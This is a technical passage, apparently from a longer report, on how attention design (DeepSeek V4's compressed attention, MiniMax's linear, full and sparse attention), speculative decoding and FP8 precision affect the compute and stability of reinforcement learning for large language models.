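Compressed sparse attention produces one entry for every 4 tokens. Each entry is a learned weighted sum over 8 tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer then scores the entries, and the main attention uses the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in V4-Pro, the larger version, or 512 in V4-Flash. Heavily compressed attention produces one entry for every 128 tokens, without overlap. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to use them all.

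A token can't use the compressed entry for its own block, because that entry would include tokens the model hasn't written yet. Both kinds of layer therefore also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that compression complicates drafting several tokens at once, because each compressed entry mixes information from several tokens and is valid only for the exact text that produced it. The software has to keep the entries consistent with the text as it accepts or rejects drafts.

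DeepSeek reports that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per token and 10% of its cache. The vLLM developers' calculation supports the cache figure. With both caches at 16 bits, they get 9.62 GiB for V4 and 83.9 GiB for V3.2, a ratio of 11.5%, and V4 stores much of its cache at lower precision. DeepSeek also says that V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common grouped-query design with 8 KV heads of size 128, which is the design M2 uses. At that rate, the cache for a 100,000-token rollout would take about half a gigabyte instead of 25 gigabytes.

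The published settings reproduce DeepSeek's FLOPs figure if V3.2's indexer has the same number and size of heads as V4's. DeepSeek counts FLOPs in 8-bit equivalents, so 16-bit attention counts double and V4's 4-bit indexer counts half. At a million tokens of context, V3.2 needs 1,143 billion FLOPs per token and V4-Pro needs 307 billion, or 27% as many. The same method gives 10% for V4-Flash, which also matches DeepSeek's figure.

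### Why the savings are smaller at ordinary lengths

Few reinforcement learning rollouts come near a million tokens. Many are between 10,000 and 60,000, and at those lengths the same calculation gives much smaller savings for V4-Pro.

| Context, in tokens | V3.2, billion FLOPs per token | V4-Pro, billion FLOPs per token | V4-Pro relative to V3.2 | V4-Flash relative to V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
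| 10,000 | 154 | 120 | 78% | 20% |
| 32,000 | 176 | 124 | 71% | 19% |
| 60,000 | 204 | 130 | 64% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,143 | 307 | 27% | 10% |

At a million tokens, V3.2's indexer accounts for almost nine tenths of its arithmetic, because it is the only part that still scores every earlier token. V4 cuts the indexer's compute about sixteenfold by using it in only half of the layers, giving it a quarter as many entries to score, and running it at half the precision. At 10,000 tokens, V3.2's indexer accounts for less than a tenth of the arithmetic, so reducing it saves little. V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, compared with V3.2's 37 billion, which offsets part of the saving. V4-Flash needs much less arithmetic than V3.2 at every length. At 10,000 tokens, about 40% of its saving comes from having only 13 billion active parameters, and the rest comes from using less compute for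 attention.

At 10,000 tokens, V4-Pro's cache is about 12% the size of V3.2's at the same precision, and this ratio barely changes with length. But at that length the cache is a small part of the total memory. A hundred rollouts need 86 GB of cache in V3.2, whose weights take up 671 GB at one byte each. V4-Pro needs only about 11 GB of cache, but its 1.6 trillion parameters take up at least 800 GB, even with most of them stored in half a byte, so it needs more memory in total. At 60,000 tokens, V3.2's caches grow to more than 500 GB, and V4-Pro needs less total memory than V3.2.

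In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a different sparse design whose savings also shrink at shorter lengths. It selects blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens, and keeps 16 blocks for each group of query heads. For a test model with 6 billion active parameters, they report that attention takes 28.4 times less arithmetic at a million tokens. Their formula gives a factor of about 10 at 60,000 tokens, 6 at 32,000 and 2.3 at 10,000. Including the model's arithmetic outside attention, the total falls by a factor of about 19 at a million tokens, 3.3 at 60,000 and 1.25 at 10,000.

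At a million tokens, Lai and colleagues measured a 7.6-fold decode speed-up, far below the 28.4-fold reduction in arithmetic. They attribute the gap to the work of selecting blocks and to less regular memory access. Memory traffic alone could account for most of the gap. With 4 KV heads of size 128, full attention reads 2,048 bytes per earlier token in each layer at 16 bits. The sparse version must still read an index key for every token, which takes 256 bytes if it has 128 entries. Memory traffic would then fall by a factor of 7.9 at a million tokens, close to the measured speed-up. At 10,000 tokens it would fall by a factor of 3, more than the arithmetic does.

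### Which designs also make training cheaper

A smaller KV cache barely helps the trainer, because the trainer doesn't reread the cache for each token. It benefits instead from designs that reduce arithmetic. The 6N rule understates that benefit because it leaves out attention. For M2, attention accounts for 28% of the trainer's arithmetic on 10,000-token rollouts and 70% on 60,000-token rollouts. At the longer length, the true total is more than three times the 6N estimate.

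| Design | Saving in decode | Saving in the trainer's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters | Arithmetic outside attention; little weight traffic in large batches | Same proportion, outside attention |
| Grouped-query attention | Cache size and traffic | None |
| Latent compression | Cache size and traffic | None |
| Sliding windows | Cache size, traffic and attention arithmetic | Yes, on texts longer than the window |
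| Linear attention | Cache size, traffic and attention arithmetic | Yes, on long texts |
| Sparse selection, as in V3.2 | Traffic and attention arithmetic | Yes, if the trainer uses it too |
| Compressed sequences, as in V4 | Cache size, traffic and attention arithmetic | Yes, if the trainer uses them too |

Less arithmetic does not always mean less time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* notes that many linear designs are limited by memory bandwidth even in training, where full attention makes good use of the chip's arithmetic units. Sparse selection also needs special software, because each token uses a different set of earlier tokens. Lai and colleagues had to write new low-level GPU code for it, including code to train the component that selects the blocks.

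DeepSeek uses sparse attention throughout V3.2's post-training, so both the generator and the trainer benefit. It trained V4 with full attention first, then switched to sparse attention once the training texts reached 64,000 tokens. Other methods add sparsity to a finished full-attention model only when it generates text. As Lai and colleagues point out, these leave the cost of training unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they would also make the generator compute different probabilities from the trainer, because the two would use different parts of the text to predict the same token.

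## Have models with cheaper attention been cheaper to train by reinforcement learning?

The clearest evidence is a small matched comparison in which sliding-window attention reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning, though the saving was much smaller than the best speedup in generation. In *Architecture-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with full attention and with sliding windows of three sizes. The largest window, about 8,000 tokens, cut the GPU-hours of a 900-step run by 32% and left the scores almost unchanged. Smaller windows reduced the compute per step further, but the model then needed more steps to reach the same scores, or never reached them.

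MiniMax's history is the nearest thing to an experiment on large models. The company built one reasoning model mostly on linear attention, returned to full attention for the next, and then moved to sparse attention. It also changed much else between the three models, so comparing their training costs doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But its accounts do describe what went wrong in training and which abilities suffered under the designs that needed less compute.

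### M1's three-week run

MiniMax released M1 in June 2025. The model has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token, and seven of every eight layers use linear attention. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needs less than half as many FLOPs as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many to generate 100,000. These are theoretical counts. For short answers, M1 needs more arithmetic than R1 because it has 24% more active parameters.

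The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $534,700 in rental. That is 258,048 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumes.

We can't tell from the bill how much linear attention saved, because MiniMax did not train an otherwise identical model with full attention. Comparing M1 with R1 doesn't help much either. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took about 142,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, and M1's run took 1.8 times as many. But M1's training was also more demanding, with rollouts of up to 40,000 and later 80,000 tokens and some tasks that involved repairing real software in sandboxes. M1 also ended up with better scores than R1, including 56.0% against 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

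The $534,700 also excludes continued pre-training, the largest part of the work on M1. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained the underlying model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, this would take about 1.45 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, more than five times as many as the reinforcement learning took.

### A new algorithm at the same time

M1's training cost depends on its algorithm as well as its attention. MiniMax first tried GRPO, which did poorly, and traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often begin a change of direction in the reasoning, but the model gave them low probabilities before reinforcement learning. A single update could raise such a token's probability past GRPO's limit, and clipping then excluded the token from later updates on the same rollouts. MiniMax made 16 updates with each batch, so a token could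 contribute to the first update and be excluded from the other 15.

MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, limits how much a token counts but never drops it. In the form MiniMax used, each token's coefficient in the gradient is

min(ρ, 1 + ε) · A

where ρ is again the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, A is the advantage, and the trainer treats ρ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Take a token with an advantage of 1.73 that has become three times as likely since the generator wrote it. With ε at 0.2, GRPO gives this token a coefficient of zero, and CISPO gives it 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08.

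MiniMax tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with full attention. CISPO needed half as many training steps to match the 2024 AIME score of DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards uninformative groups. If the same held for M1, training it with DAPO would have taken about 516,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $1 million. CISPO could therefore account for a large part of the saving, and developers can use it with any kind of attention.

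The two changes may not be independent, though. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the clipping problem was particularly pronounced in the hybrid architecture, so some of CISPO's benefit to M1 may have come from fixing a problem that would have been milder in a full-attention model.

### The precision fault

For a time, M1's reward did not rise. The trainer and the generator had identical weights, but their probabilities for the same tokens had a correlation of only about 0.9. MiniMax checked the model layer by layer and found the main source of error in the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some of the values there were very large, and low-precision formats round large numbers coarsely.

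In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can shift a score in that range by up to 0.25. Probabilities depend on the exponential of the score, so this can change a token's odds by up to 28%. With a clipping limit of 20%, the trainer could treat this error as a large change in the policy, even though the weights were identical.

MiniMax switched the output layer to 32-bit arithmetic. The correlation rose to about 0.99 and stayed there, and the reward began to increase.

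It isn't clear that linear attention caused the fault. MiniMax had not seen it in smaller models with full attention, but those models were also dense, meaning they used all their parameters for every token. The larger size, the mixture of experts and the linear layers could each have contributed. Liu and colleagues compute the output scores in 32 bits for their full-attention models too.

M1's training needed other fixes. Its optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, which the training framework verl sets to 10⁻⁸ by default. Most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, so the constant would have been at least a million times larger than the gradient and would have shrunk the updates to almost nothing. MiniMax lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵. Some rollouts also repeated themselves endlessly, so the generator stopped any rollout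 in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99.

Later, as MiniMax raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five steps, the ends of the rollouts became garbled. Wrong answers had grown longer much faster than correct ones and reached the limit first, so the last part of the window received mostly negative updates. MiniMax changed how it averaged the loss and tightened its limits on the size of updates.

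A developer using a new architecture has to find faults like these by experiment, and the price of one successful run doesn't include the cost of the failed runs.

### M2's return to full attention

MiniMax used full attention in every layer of its next model, M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid design behind M1 had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including tests of mathematics and long documents. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax then developed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the design had other hidden weaknesses.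 These questions are difficult to settle because harder tasks require far more compute to distinguish a real difference between two designs from chance.

For M2, MiniMax also tried replacing some full-attention layers with sliding-window attention. It continued pre-training these hybrids, in many configurations, on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares a hybrid with the full-attention model after pre-training and after supervised fine-tuning.

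| Test | Stage | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Pre-training | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, word extraction, 32K tokens | Pre-training | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, word extraction, 128K tokens | Pre-training | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Fine-tuning | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | Fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
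| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |

On RULER, a synthetic test of finding information in long texts, the two models tie at 32,000 tokens, but the hybrid falls 18 points behind at 128,000. The results on agent tasks are less consistent. The hybrid solved about 22 fewer of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but did better on retail customer service. MiniMax concluded that sliding windows do serious harm only beyond about 32,000 tokens, but many agent tasks are longer than that.

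Sun suspects that the damage was hard to undo because MiniMax introduced the windows after some attention heads had specialised in retrieving information from far back in the text. Heads specialise in this way early in pre-training, and continued pre-training hardly changes them. MiniMax could have kept full attention for these heads, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all.

The other reasons concerned software and hardware. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but in practice memory bandwidth limits many linear designs. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding, so the generator can't store its state as compactly. And when MiniMax designed M2, the software for linear attention lacked good support for reusing the cache of a shared prompt and for speculative decoding, both of which make generation cheaper.

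MiniMax greatly reduced computation outside attention by cutting the number of active parameters from 45.9 billion in M1 to 9.8 billion in M2. M1 needs 91.8 billion FLOPs per token outside attention. M2's FLOPs per token, including attention, reach that level only after about 47,000 tokens of text. Over a complete rollout of up to 95,000 tokens, M2 therefore uses fewer FLOPs in total than M1 uses outside attention alone. This comparison leaves out memory traffic, which grows quickly with length in M2.

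None of the tests in the table were run after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether further training would have closed the gaps. They also cover sliding-window attention, whereas M1 used linear attention.

### M3 and sparse attention

MiniMax announced M3 on 1 June 2026, with sparse attention and a context of up to a million tokens. The company wanted the model to handle longer agent tasks, for which full attention required too much compute. At a million tokens, M3 uses a twentieth of the compute per token that the previous generation, M2, would use, and decodes more than 15 times as fast. M2 was limited to 192,000 tokens, so it could not have been used at the length in this comparison.

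M3 avoids the main weakness of M2's rejected hybrids by keeping the old keys and values that a sliding window would discard. The attention heads that retrieve distant information can still reach it, as long as the model selects the right blocks.

MiniMax also tested this design against a matched model with full attention. Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention, another used sparse attention almost from the start, and the third switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The first two had nearly identical losses throughout training. The third was slightly weaker than the full-attention version on some short tasks. For example, it scored 57.9% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 61.0% for full attention.

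After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. The converted model lost 1.4 points on the word-extraction tasks, where M2's hybrid had lost 18.

Software support had also improved. The vLLM team supported prompt reuse and speculative decoding for M3 from the day of its release. The team also reported that Nvidia's reinforcement learning framework, NeMo RL, could train M3 with GRPO, using vLLM to generate the rollouts. The training runs so far were short, and the developers were still checking whether longer ones would converge.

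In October 2026 MiniMax extended sparse attention to the first three layers in M3.1 Flash, where M3 had kept full attention, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B*, a Chinese news report. M3.1 Flash has 23 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as M2, so its training cost would differ from M2's even if both used the same attention.

MiniMax's three designs therefore all lack a reinforcement learning comparison with a matching full-attention model. M1 had no such counterpart, the comparisons for M2 stopped at fine-tuning, and Lai and colleagues compared their models after pre-training and name reinforcement learning as a next step. Tencent disclosed too few details about Hunyuan-T1, an earlier reasoning model built on a state-space design, to provide that comparison.

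### The same model with four kinds of attention

Liu and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a much smaller model. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has full attention, and made three copies in which every layer used a sliding window of about 8,000, 4,000 or 2,000 tokens. They fine-tuned all four models on the same 42 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, then trained them by reinforcement learning with CISPO on the same 49,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and answers of up to 64,000 tokens. They tuned the training settings on the full-attention model and reused them for the others, which if anything favours full attention.

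The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Attention | Score after fine-tuning | Score after 900 steps | GPU-hours for 900 steps | Score after 466–498 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 48.6 | 65.9 | 498 | 65.9 (900 steps) |
| 8,000-token window | 42.5 | 65.5 | 337 | 66.6 (1,200 steps) |
| 4,000-token window | 39.6 | 63.5 | 285 | 66.0 (1,400 steps) |
| 2,000-token window | 30.8 | 59.6 | 225 | 63.4 (1,700 steps) |

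After fine-tuning alone, a developer would probably have rejected all three windows. After 900 steps of reinforcement learning, the largest had almost caught up.

The middle window made each step 43% cheaper but reduced the cost of matching full attention by only 5%, from 498 GPU-hours to 474, because the model needed 1,400 steps instead of 900. With the largest window, interpolating between the two scores in the table suggests that the model would have matched full attention after about 385 GPU-hours, a saving of 23%. The smallest window made each step 55% cheaper, but the model did not match full attention within 2,500 steps, and its best score was 63.4%.

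With a higher target, the model with the largest window still needs the fewest GPU-hours, but the one with the middle window no longer needs fewer than full attention. Within 2,500 steps, the full-attention model peaked at 68.1% after 1,300 steps, the largest-window model at 68.6% after 1,500, and the middle-window model at 68.2% after 2,200. At the average compute per step in the table, reaching these peaks would take about 720 GPU-hours with full attention, 580 with the largest window and 750 with the middle one.

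These score differences are all small. Each score has a margin of about 0.8 points, which reflects only the randomness in the model's answers during testing. Scores from a second training run with the same settings might differ by more than that.

The savings are also much smaller than the gain in decoding speed under ideal conditions. With 32,000 tokens of context and as many rollouts as would fit in memory, the 4,000-token window generated tokens 6.2 times as fast as full attention. On answers averaging 10,000 tokens, the gain was 2.1-fold, or 2.5-fold once Liu and colleagues accounted for the windowed model's shorter answers. For the training run as a whole, each step was only 1.75 times cheaper.

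Nearly all of that saving seems to come from generation. In fine-tuning, which involves no generation, the 4,000-token window reduced GPU-hours by only 14%, from 615 to 528.

In this comparison the full-attention model also needed fine-tuning, so converting the other models took no extra compute. A developer who already has a fine-tuned full-attention model would have to fine-tune it again to convert it. When Liu and colleagues switched such a model to the smallest window without more fine-tuning, its score fell from 48.6% to 20.5%. Fine-tuning with the 8,000-token window took 560 GPU-hours, while the window saved only 161 GPU-hours in a 900-step run. The developer would recover the compute spent on conversion only over several runs, or through savings when the finished model is used.

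### Why reinforcement learning narrowed the gap

Liu and colleagues suggest that the windowed models did badly after fine-tuning partly because they were imitating texts written by models with full attention. A model with full attention can refer back to something it wrote 20,000 tokens earlier, which a windowed model can't see, so the windowed model can't learn how the writer arrived at the next step. In reinforcement learning, a windowed model writes its own rollouts, so the correct ones are ones it could produce within its window.

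They tested this by fine-tuning fresh copies of the original model on length-matched correct answers from different sources. The copy with a 4,000-token window scored 6.4 points below the full-attention copy when the answers came from a full-attention model, and 0.7 points below when they came from a model with a 4,000-token window. In another test, they trained the 8,000-token model for 100 steps on rollouts from the full-attention model. It reached 49.2%, compared with 54.0% when trained on its own rollouts.

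The windowed models started lower and so had more room to improve, but that doesn't explain their larger gains. Liu and colleagues gave a full-attention model less fine-tuning, so that it started at 37.5%, below the 8,000-token windowed model's 42.5%. After 200 steps, the full-attention model had gained 10.7 points and the windowed model 15.9. CISPO doesn't explain the result either, because the gap also closed in a short run with plain GRPO.

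The windowed models also came to write differently. On the 2024 AIME, average answer lengths changed as follows.

| Attention | Before reinforcement learning | After 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 36,382 tokens | 14,669 tokens |
| 8,000-token window | 36,532 tokens | 12,601 tokens |
| 4,000-token window | 39,284 tokens | 12,628 tokens |
| 2,000-token window | 38,913 tokens | 10,731 tokens |

During reinforcement learning, all four models learned to write shorter answers, unlike R1-Zero, whose answers grew longer. The four had already learned to write very long answers in fine-tuning. The windowed models shortened theirs more, which reduced the compute needed for both training and testing. But shorter answers account for only about an eighth of the time the 4,000-token model saved in testing, and windowed attention accounts for the rest.

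With the smaller windows, most correct answers were still longer than the window, 79% of them at 4,000 tokens and nearly all at 2,000. The models seem to have coped partly by repeating what they needed. In one test, Liu and colleagues told a model to add 7,898 to its result at the end. The model with the smallest window restated this instruction throughout its reasoning, whereas the full-attention model mentioned the number mostly near the end. They looked at only a few examples, but a broader measurement agrees. In answers of equal length, the windowed models' next word depended less on distant text.

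### Long inputs

A model can repeat its own intermediate results to keep them within its attention window, but it can't choose how a long document or a code repository is laid out. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Liu and colleagues tested whether their models could find a single fact in a text of 16,000 tokens. The full-attention model always found it, while the model with a 4,000-token window found it 32% of the time. This agrees with MiniMax's experience with M2, where the hybrid matched full attention on short tasks but did worse on long ones. Liu and colleagues' windowed model had no full-attention layers, so a hybrid should do better on such a test.

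Reinforcement learning on tasks with long inputs might narrow this gap too, but Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and used models no larger than 4 billion parameters. At that size, after fine-tuning, the model with a 12,000-token window scored 80.2%, compared with 84.1% for the model without it. After reinforcement learning, the gap was one point, with the windowed model trained for 2,500 steps and the other for 2,200.

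A method called Smooth Reading works around the fact-finding problem. When the 4,000-token model used it to read a long text in chunks over several rounds, it found the fact every time. In reinforcement learning, the extra rounds would increase the compute needed for each rollout.

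## What do faster decoding and lower precision save during training?

A developer can also speed up generation without redesigning the model, using methods that companies developed for serving finished models to users. But in RL the rollouts are training data, and GRPO's formulas depend on the probability of every token in them. A method that shifts those probabilities slightly may ruin a training run even if it does no visible harm in a chatbot.

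### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decode to check several tokens at once. A drafter, which takes much less compute to run than the policy, generates the next few tokens one at a time. The policy then processes the whole draft in one pass, as in prefill, and computes its own probability for each drafted token.

The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the policy's probability for the token and q is the drafter's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p > q, with probability proportional to p − q. If it accepts the whole draft, the policy's pass over the draft also supplies the next token.

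This procedure preserves the policy's output distribution, so a bad drafter wastes time but doesn't change the distribution of text the policy learns from. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the drafter gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The drafter proposes A 80% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.5/0.8, so A appears 50% of the time. The software replaces the rejected As, which are 30% of all cases, with Bs. It always accepts the drafter's own Bs, which are another 20%, so B also appears 50% of the time.

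Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, give a formula for the speed-up. If the software accepts each drafted token with probability α, a draft of γ tokens yields an average of

τ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per pass, and decoding becomes faster by a factor of

τ · T_p / (γ · T_q + T_V)

where T_p is the policy's normal time per token, T_q is the drafter's, and T_V is the time the policy takes to check a draft.

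If α is 0.8 and each draft has three tokens, each pass yields 2.95 tokens on average. Suppose the drafter takes a tenth as long per token as the policy. In a small batch, checking the draft takes about as long as generating one token, so the speed-up is 2.95/1.3, or 2.3. In a batch large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, checking can take four times as long, because the policy computes four positions for each rollout. The speed-up is then 2.95/4.3, or 0.69, so speculative decoding is slower than ordinary decoding.

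Within a training step, rollout batches start large and shrink as the shorter answers finish. Kim and colleagues therefore decode normally for the first 6–11% of the decoding steps and turn on speculative decoding once the batch is smaller. For Qwen2.5-14B, this delayed start and an adjustable draft length cut generation time by 17.1% compared with no speculation. Using speculation throughout with a fixed draft length increased generation time by 3.8%.

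Longer drafts don't necessarily help. When Iso and colleagues raised the draft length for Qwen3-8B from three tokens to five, each pass yielded more tokens, but the speed fell from 1.53 to 0.84 times normal.

### Drafters for a policy that keeps changing

A drafter trained before the run imitates the initial policy, which training changes within a few hundred updates. As the policy changes, the drafter predicts its output less accurately, so the software rejects more drafts and the speed-up shrinks.

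SRT, a method from Chang and colleagues, drafts text from earlier rollouts, so it needs no drafting model. It stores the rollouts for each problem in a tree, finds the longest recent stretch of the current answer that also occurs there, and proposes the most common continuation. New rollouts enter the tree as the policy generates them, so drafts can also come from other rollouts in the same group. SRT made rollouts up to 2.08 times as fast. On a mathematics set with GRPO, generation fell from 31.8 to 15.4 seconds per step and the whole step from 42.9 to 26.2 seconds, a 1.64-fold speed-up. These tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which may repeat itself more than a large one.

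Other attempts to reuse text have slowed generation. Kim and colleagues tested Spec-RL, which gives the policy the beginning of an old rollout to check as one long draft. Generation took 2–5% longer than ordinary decoding on all three of their models, because checking the old text took more time than reusing it saved. Iso and colleagues tried drafts built from repeated word sequences, and generation took up to twice as long.

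Kim and colleagues instead make the drafter from the policy itself. At every training step, they round a copy of its weights to 4 bits, which takes 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, and use the copy to draft tokens. The policy accepted 95–98% of the drafted tokens. Acceptance rose during training because reinforcement learning concentrated the policy's probability on fewer tokens, so rounding changed its most likely token less often. For Qwen2.5-7B, rollout time fell by 24.2% and total step time by 15.6%. When answers could run to 16,000 tokens and sampling was less random, the reductions were 40.1% and 34.0%.

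A third approach is to keep training a separate drafter during the run. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains it on each new batch of rollouts, reusing values that the trainer computes anyway. This makes weight updates take 6–20% longer. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) reports that retraining the drafter every tenth step is enough. If the drafter starts out well matched to the task, retraining may add nothing. Iso and colleagues' drafter, which had learned from the policy's own answers to the training problems, was as fast without updates as with them. For a drafter trained on general chat, updates raised the speed-up from 1.19-fold to 1.26-fold.

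*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes the same approach in large-scale training.

| Measured by | Model | Speed-up of rollouts | Speed-up of the whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.06 | 1.64 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, DAPO | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.08 |
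| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, best drafter | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | 1.72 | 1.43 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | Large-scale runs | about 2 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of their two largest models to the mixture-of-experts architecture, because checking several tokens at once requires reading the weights of more experts. Gains were also smaller on office tasks with tool calls. Rollouts became 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast, but the whole training step became only 1.26 to 1.41 times as fast, partly because of the time spent waiting for tools.

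Because the rollouts follow the same distribution, the policy should need as many steps as before, so the speed-up per step should hold for the whole run. Wang and colleagues' learning curves are consistent with this, as rewards and accuracy stayed close to those of a run without a drafter.

### Rounding the numbers

Most training uses BF16, the 16-bit format in which MiniMax-M1's output scores lost precision. FP8 uses 8 bits per number, so the chip reads half as many bytes. Recent chips also do twice as much arithmetic per second in FP8 as in BF16. The software converts a block of numbers to FP8 by dividing them by a shared scale, so that the largest fits the format, and rounding each to the nearest available value.

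*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much FP8 speeds up rollouts. With FP8 in the linear layers, which hold nearly all the weights, a dense 8-billion-parameter model generated tokens 10–20% faster and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts 30–50% faster. For the smaller model, storing the KV cache in FP8 gave a 38% gain, and both changes together gave 44%. That model's answers ran to 20,000 tokens, and in BF16 the cache often filled up, so the generator had to interrupt rollouts and repeat work. Storing the cache in FP8 doubled the number of tokens that fit.

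In *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision*, NVIDIA measured similar speedups of 15–25% from using FP8 in the linear layers and about 48% for rollouts when the cache and attention also used it. If generation takes 70% of a step, the 48% speedup would make the whole step about 1.29 times as fast. Recomputing the cache's scales after each update takes 2–3% of the step, which lowers this to about 1.25.

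### Why the trainer's probabilities have to match

Rollout-training mismatch means that the generator and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same token despite having identical weights. It is separate from staleness, in which the weights differ. Rounding to lower precision increases the mismatch that already exists in BF16. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a rounding error can also change which token the generator picks, so the rest of the rollout continues from different text.

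To see the harm, suppose the trainer's copy of the policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and both lead to the right answer. Other rollouts in the group failed earlier, so every rollout that reaches this choice has an advantage of 1. If the generator used the same probabilities, 100 such rollouts would contain about 50 As and 50 Bs. The updates would cancel out, as they should, because neither token is better.

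Now suppose rounding makes the generator pick A with probability 0.6. The batch contains 60 As and 40 Bs, and the trainer makes A more likely only because of the rounding.

Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each token's contribution by

w = probability in the trainer / probability in the generator

Here w is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for B, so the 60 As count as 50 and the 40 Bs also count as 50. This weight is separate from GRPO's ratio ρ, which compares the policy before and after an update.

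If the generator had picked B with a probability of only 0.1, each B would get a weight of 5, and a few tokens would dominate the update. Qiu and colleagues therefore cap w at 2, a method called truncated importance sampling. The ten Bs would then count as 20 and the 90 As as 50. Some bias towards A remains, but far less than without any weighting.

An exact correction for a whole rollout would multiply the weights of all its tokens. Two As in a row, each with the probabilities above, would get a combined weight of 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69. Over thousands of tokens, the product can approach zero or become very large, so most systems weight each token separately. Weighting tokens separately is an approximation that works only while the weights stay near 1.

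### FP8 in generation only, or throughout?

NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics for 4,000 steps in three ways. Validation accuracy was 0.616 with BF16 throughout, 0.613 with FP8 in the linear layers of both generator and trainer, and 0.586 with FP8 in generation only. Importance sampling narrowed the gap for generation-only FP8 but did not close it. Reaching the higher accuracy with generation-only FP8 would require longer training, and may not be possible.

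Qiu and colleagues saw a larger failure in the 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. With FP8 rollouts, BF16 training and capped weights, the mismatch grew until accuracy dropped sharply around step 700. Small rounding differences can send a token to different experts in the generator and the trainer, so the two compute quite different results. The run that used FP8 for both rollouts and training stayed close to BF16. It didn't speed up the trainer significantly, so its main benefit was stability. For the dense 8-billion-parameter model, capped weights were enough to keep FP8 rollouts level with BF16.

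Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found nearly the opposite. Qwen3-8B trained stably with FP8 rollouts and BF16 updates, but when the trainer also used FP8, the model began to produce garbled text after about 100 steps. They traced the fault to clipping. The ratio ρ is one rounded probability divided by another, so its relative error was 1.7 to 2.9 times that of a single probability. A token in a garbled rollout might have a true ratio of 0.85, which rounding changes to 0.79. That is below GRPO's usual limit of 0.8, so the trainer stops penalising the token and garbled answers become more common.

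Chen and colleagues solved this by adjusting the clipping limits. Every 20 steps, they also computed ρ in BF16 and chose new limits that clipped the same share of negative tokens as BF16 would. This restored accuracy to about the BF16 level, with up to 1.5 times the training throughput.

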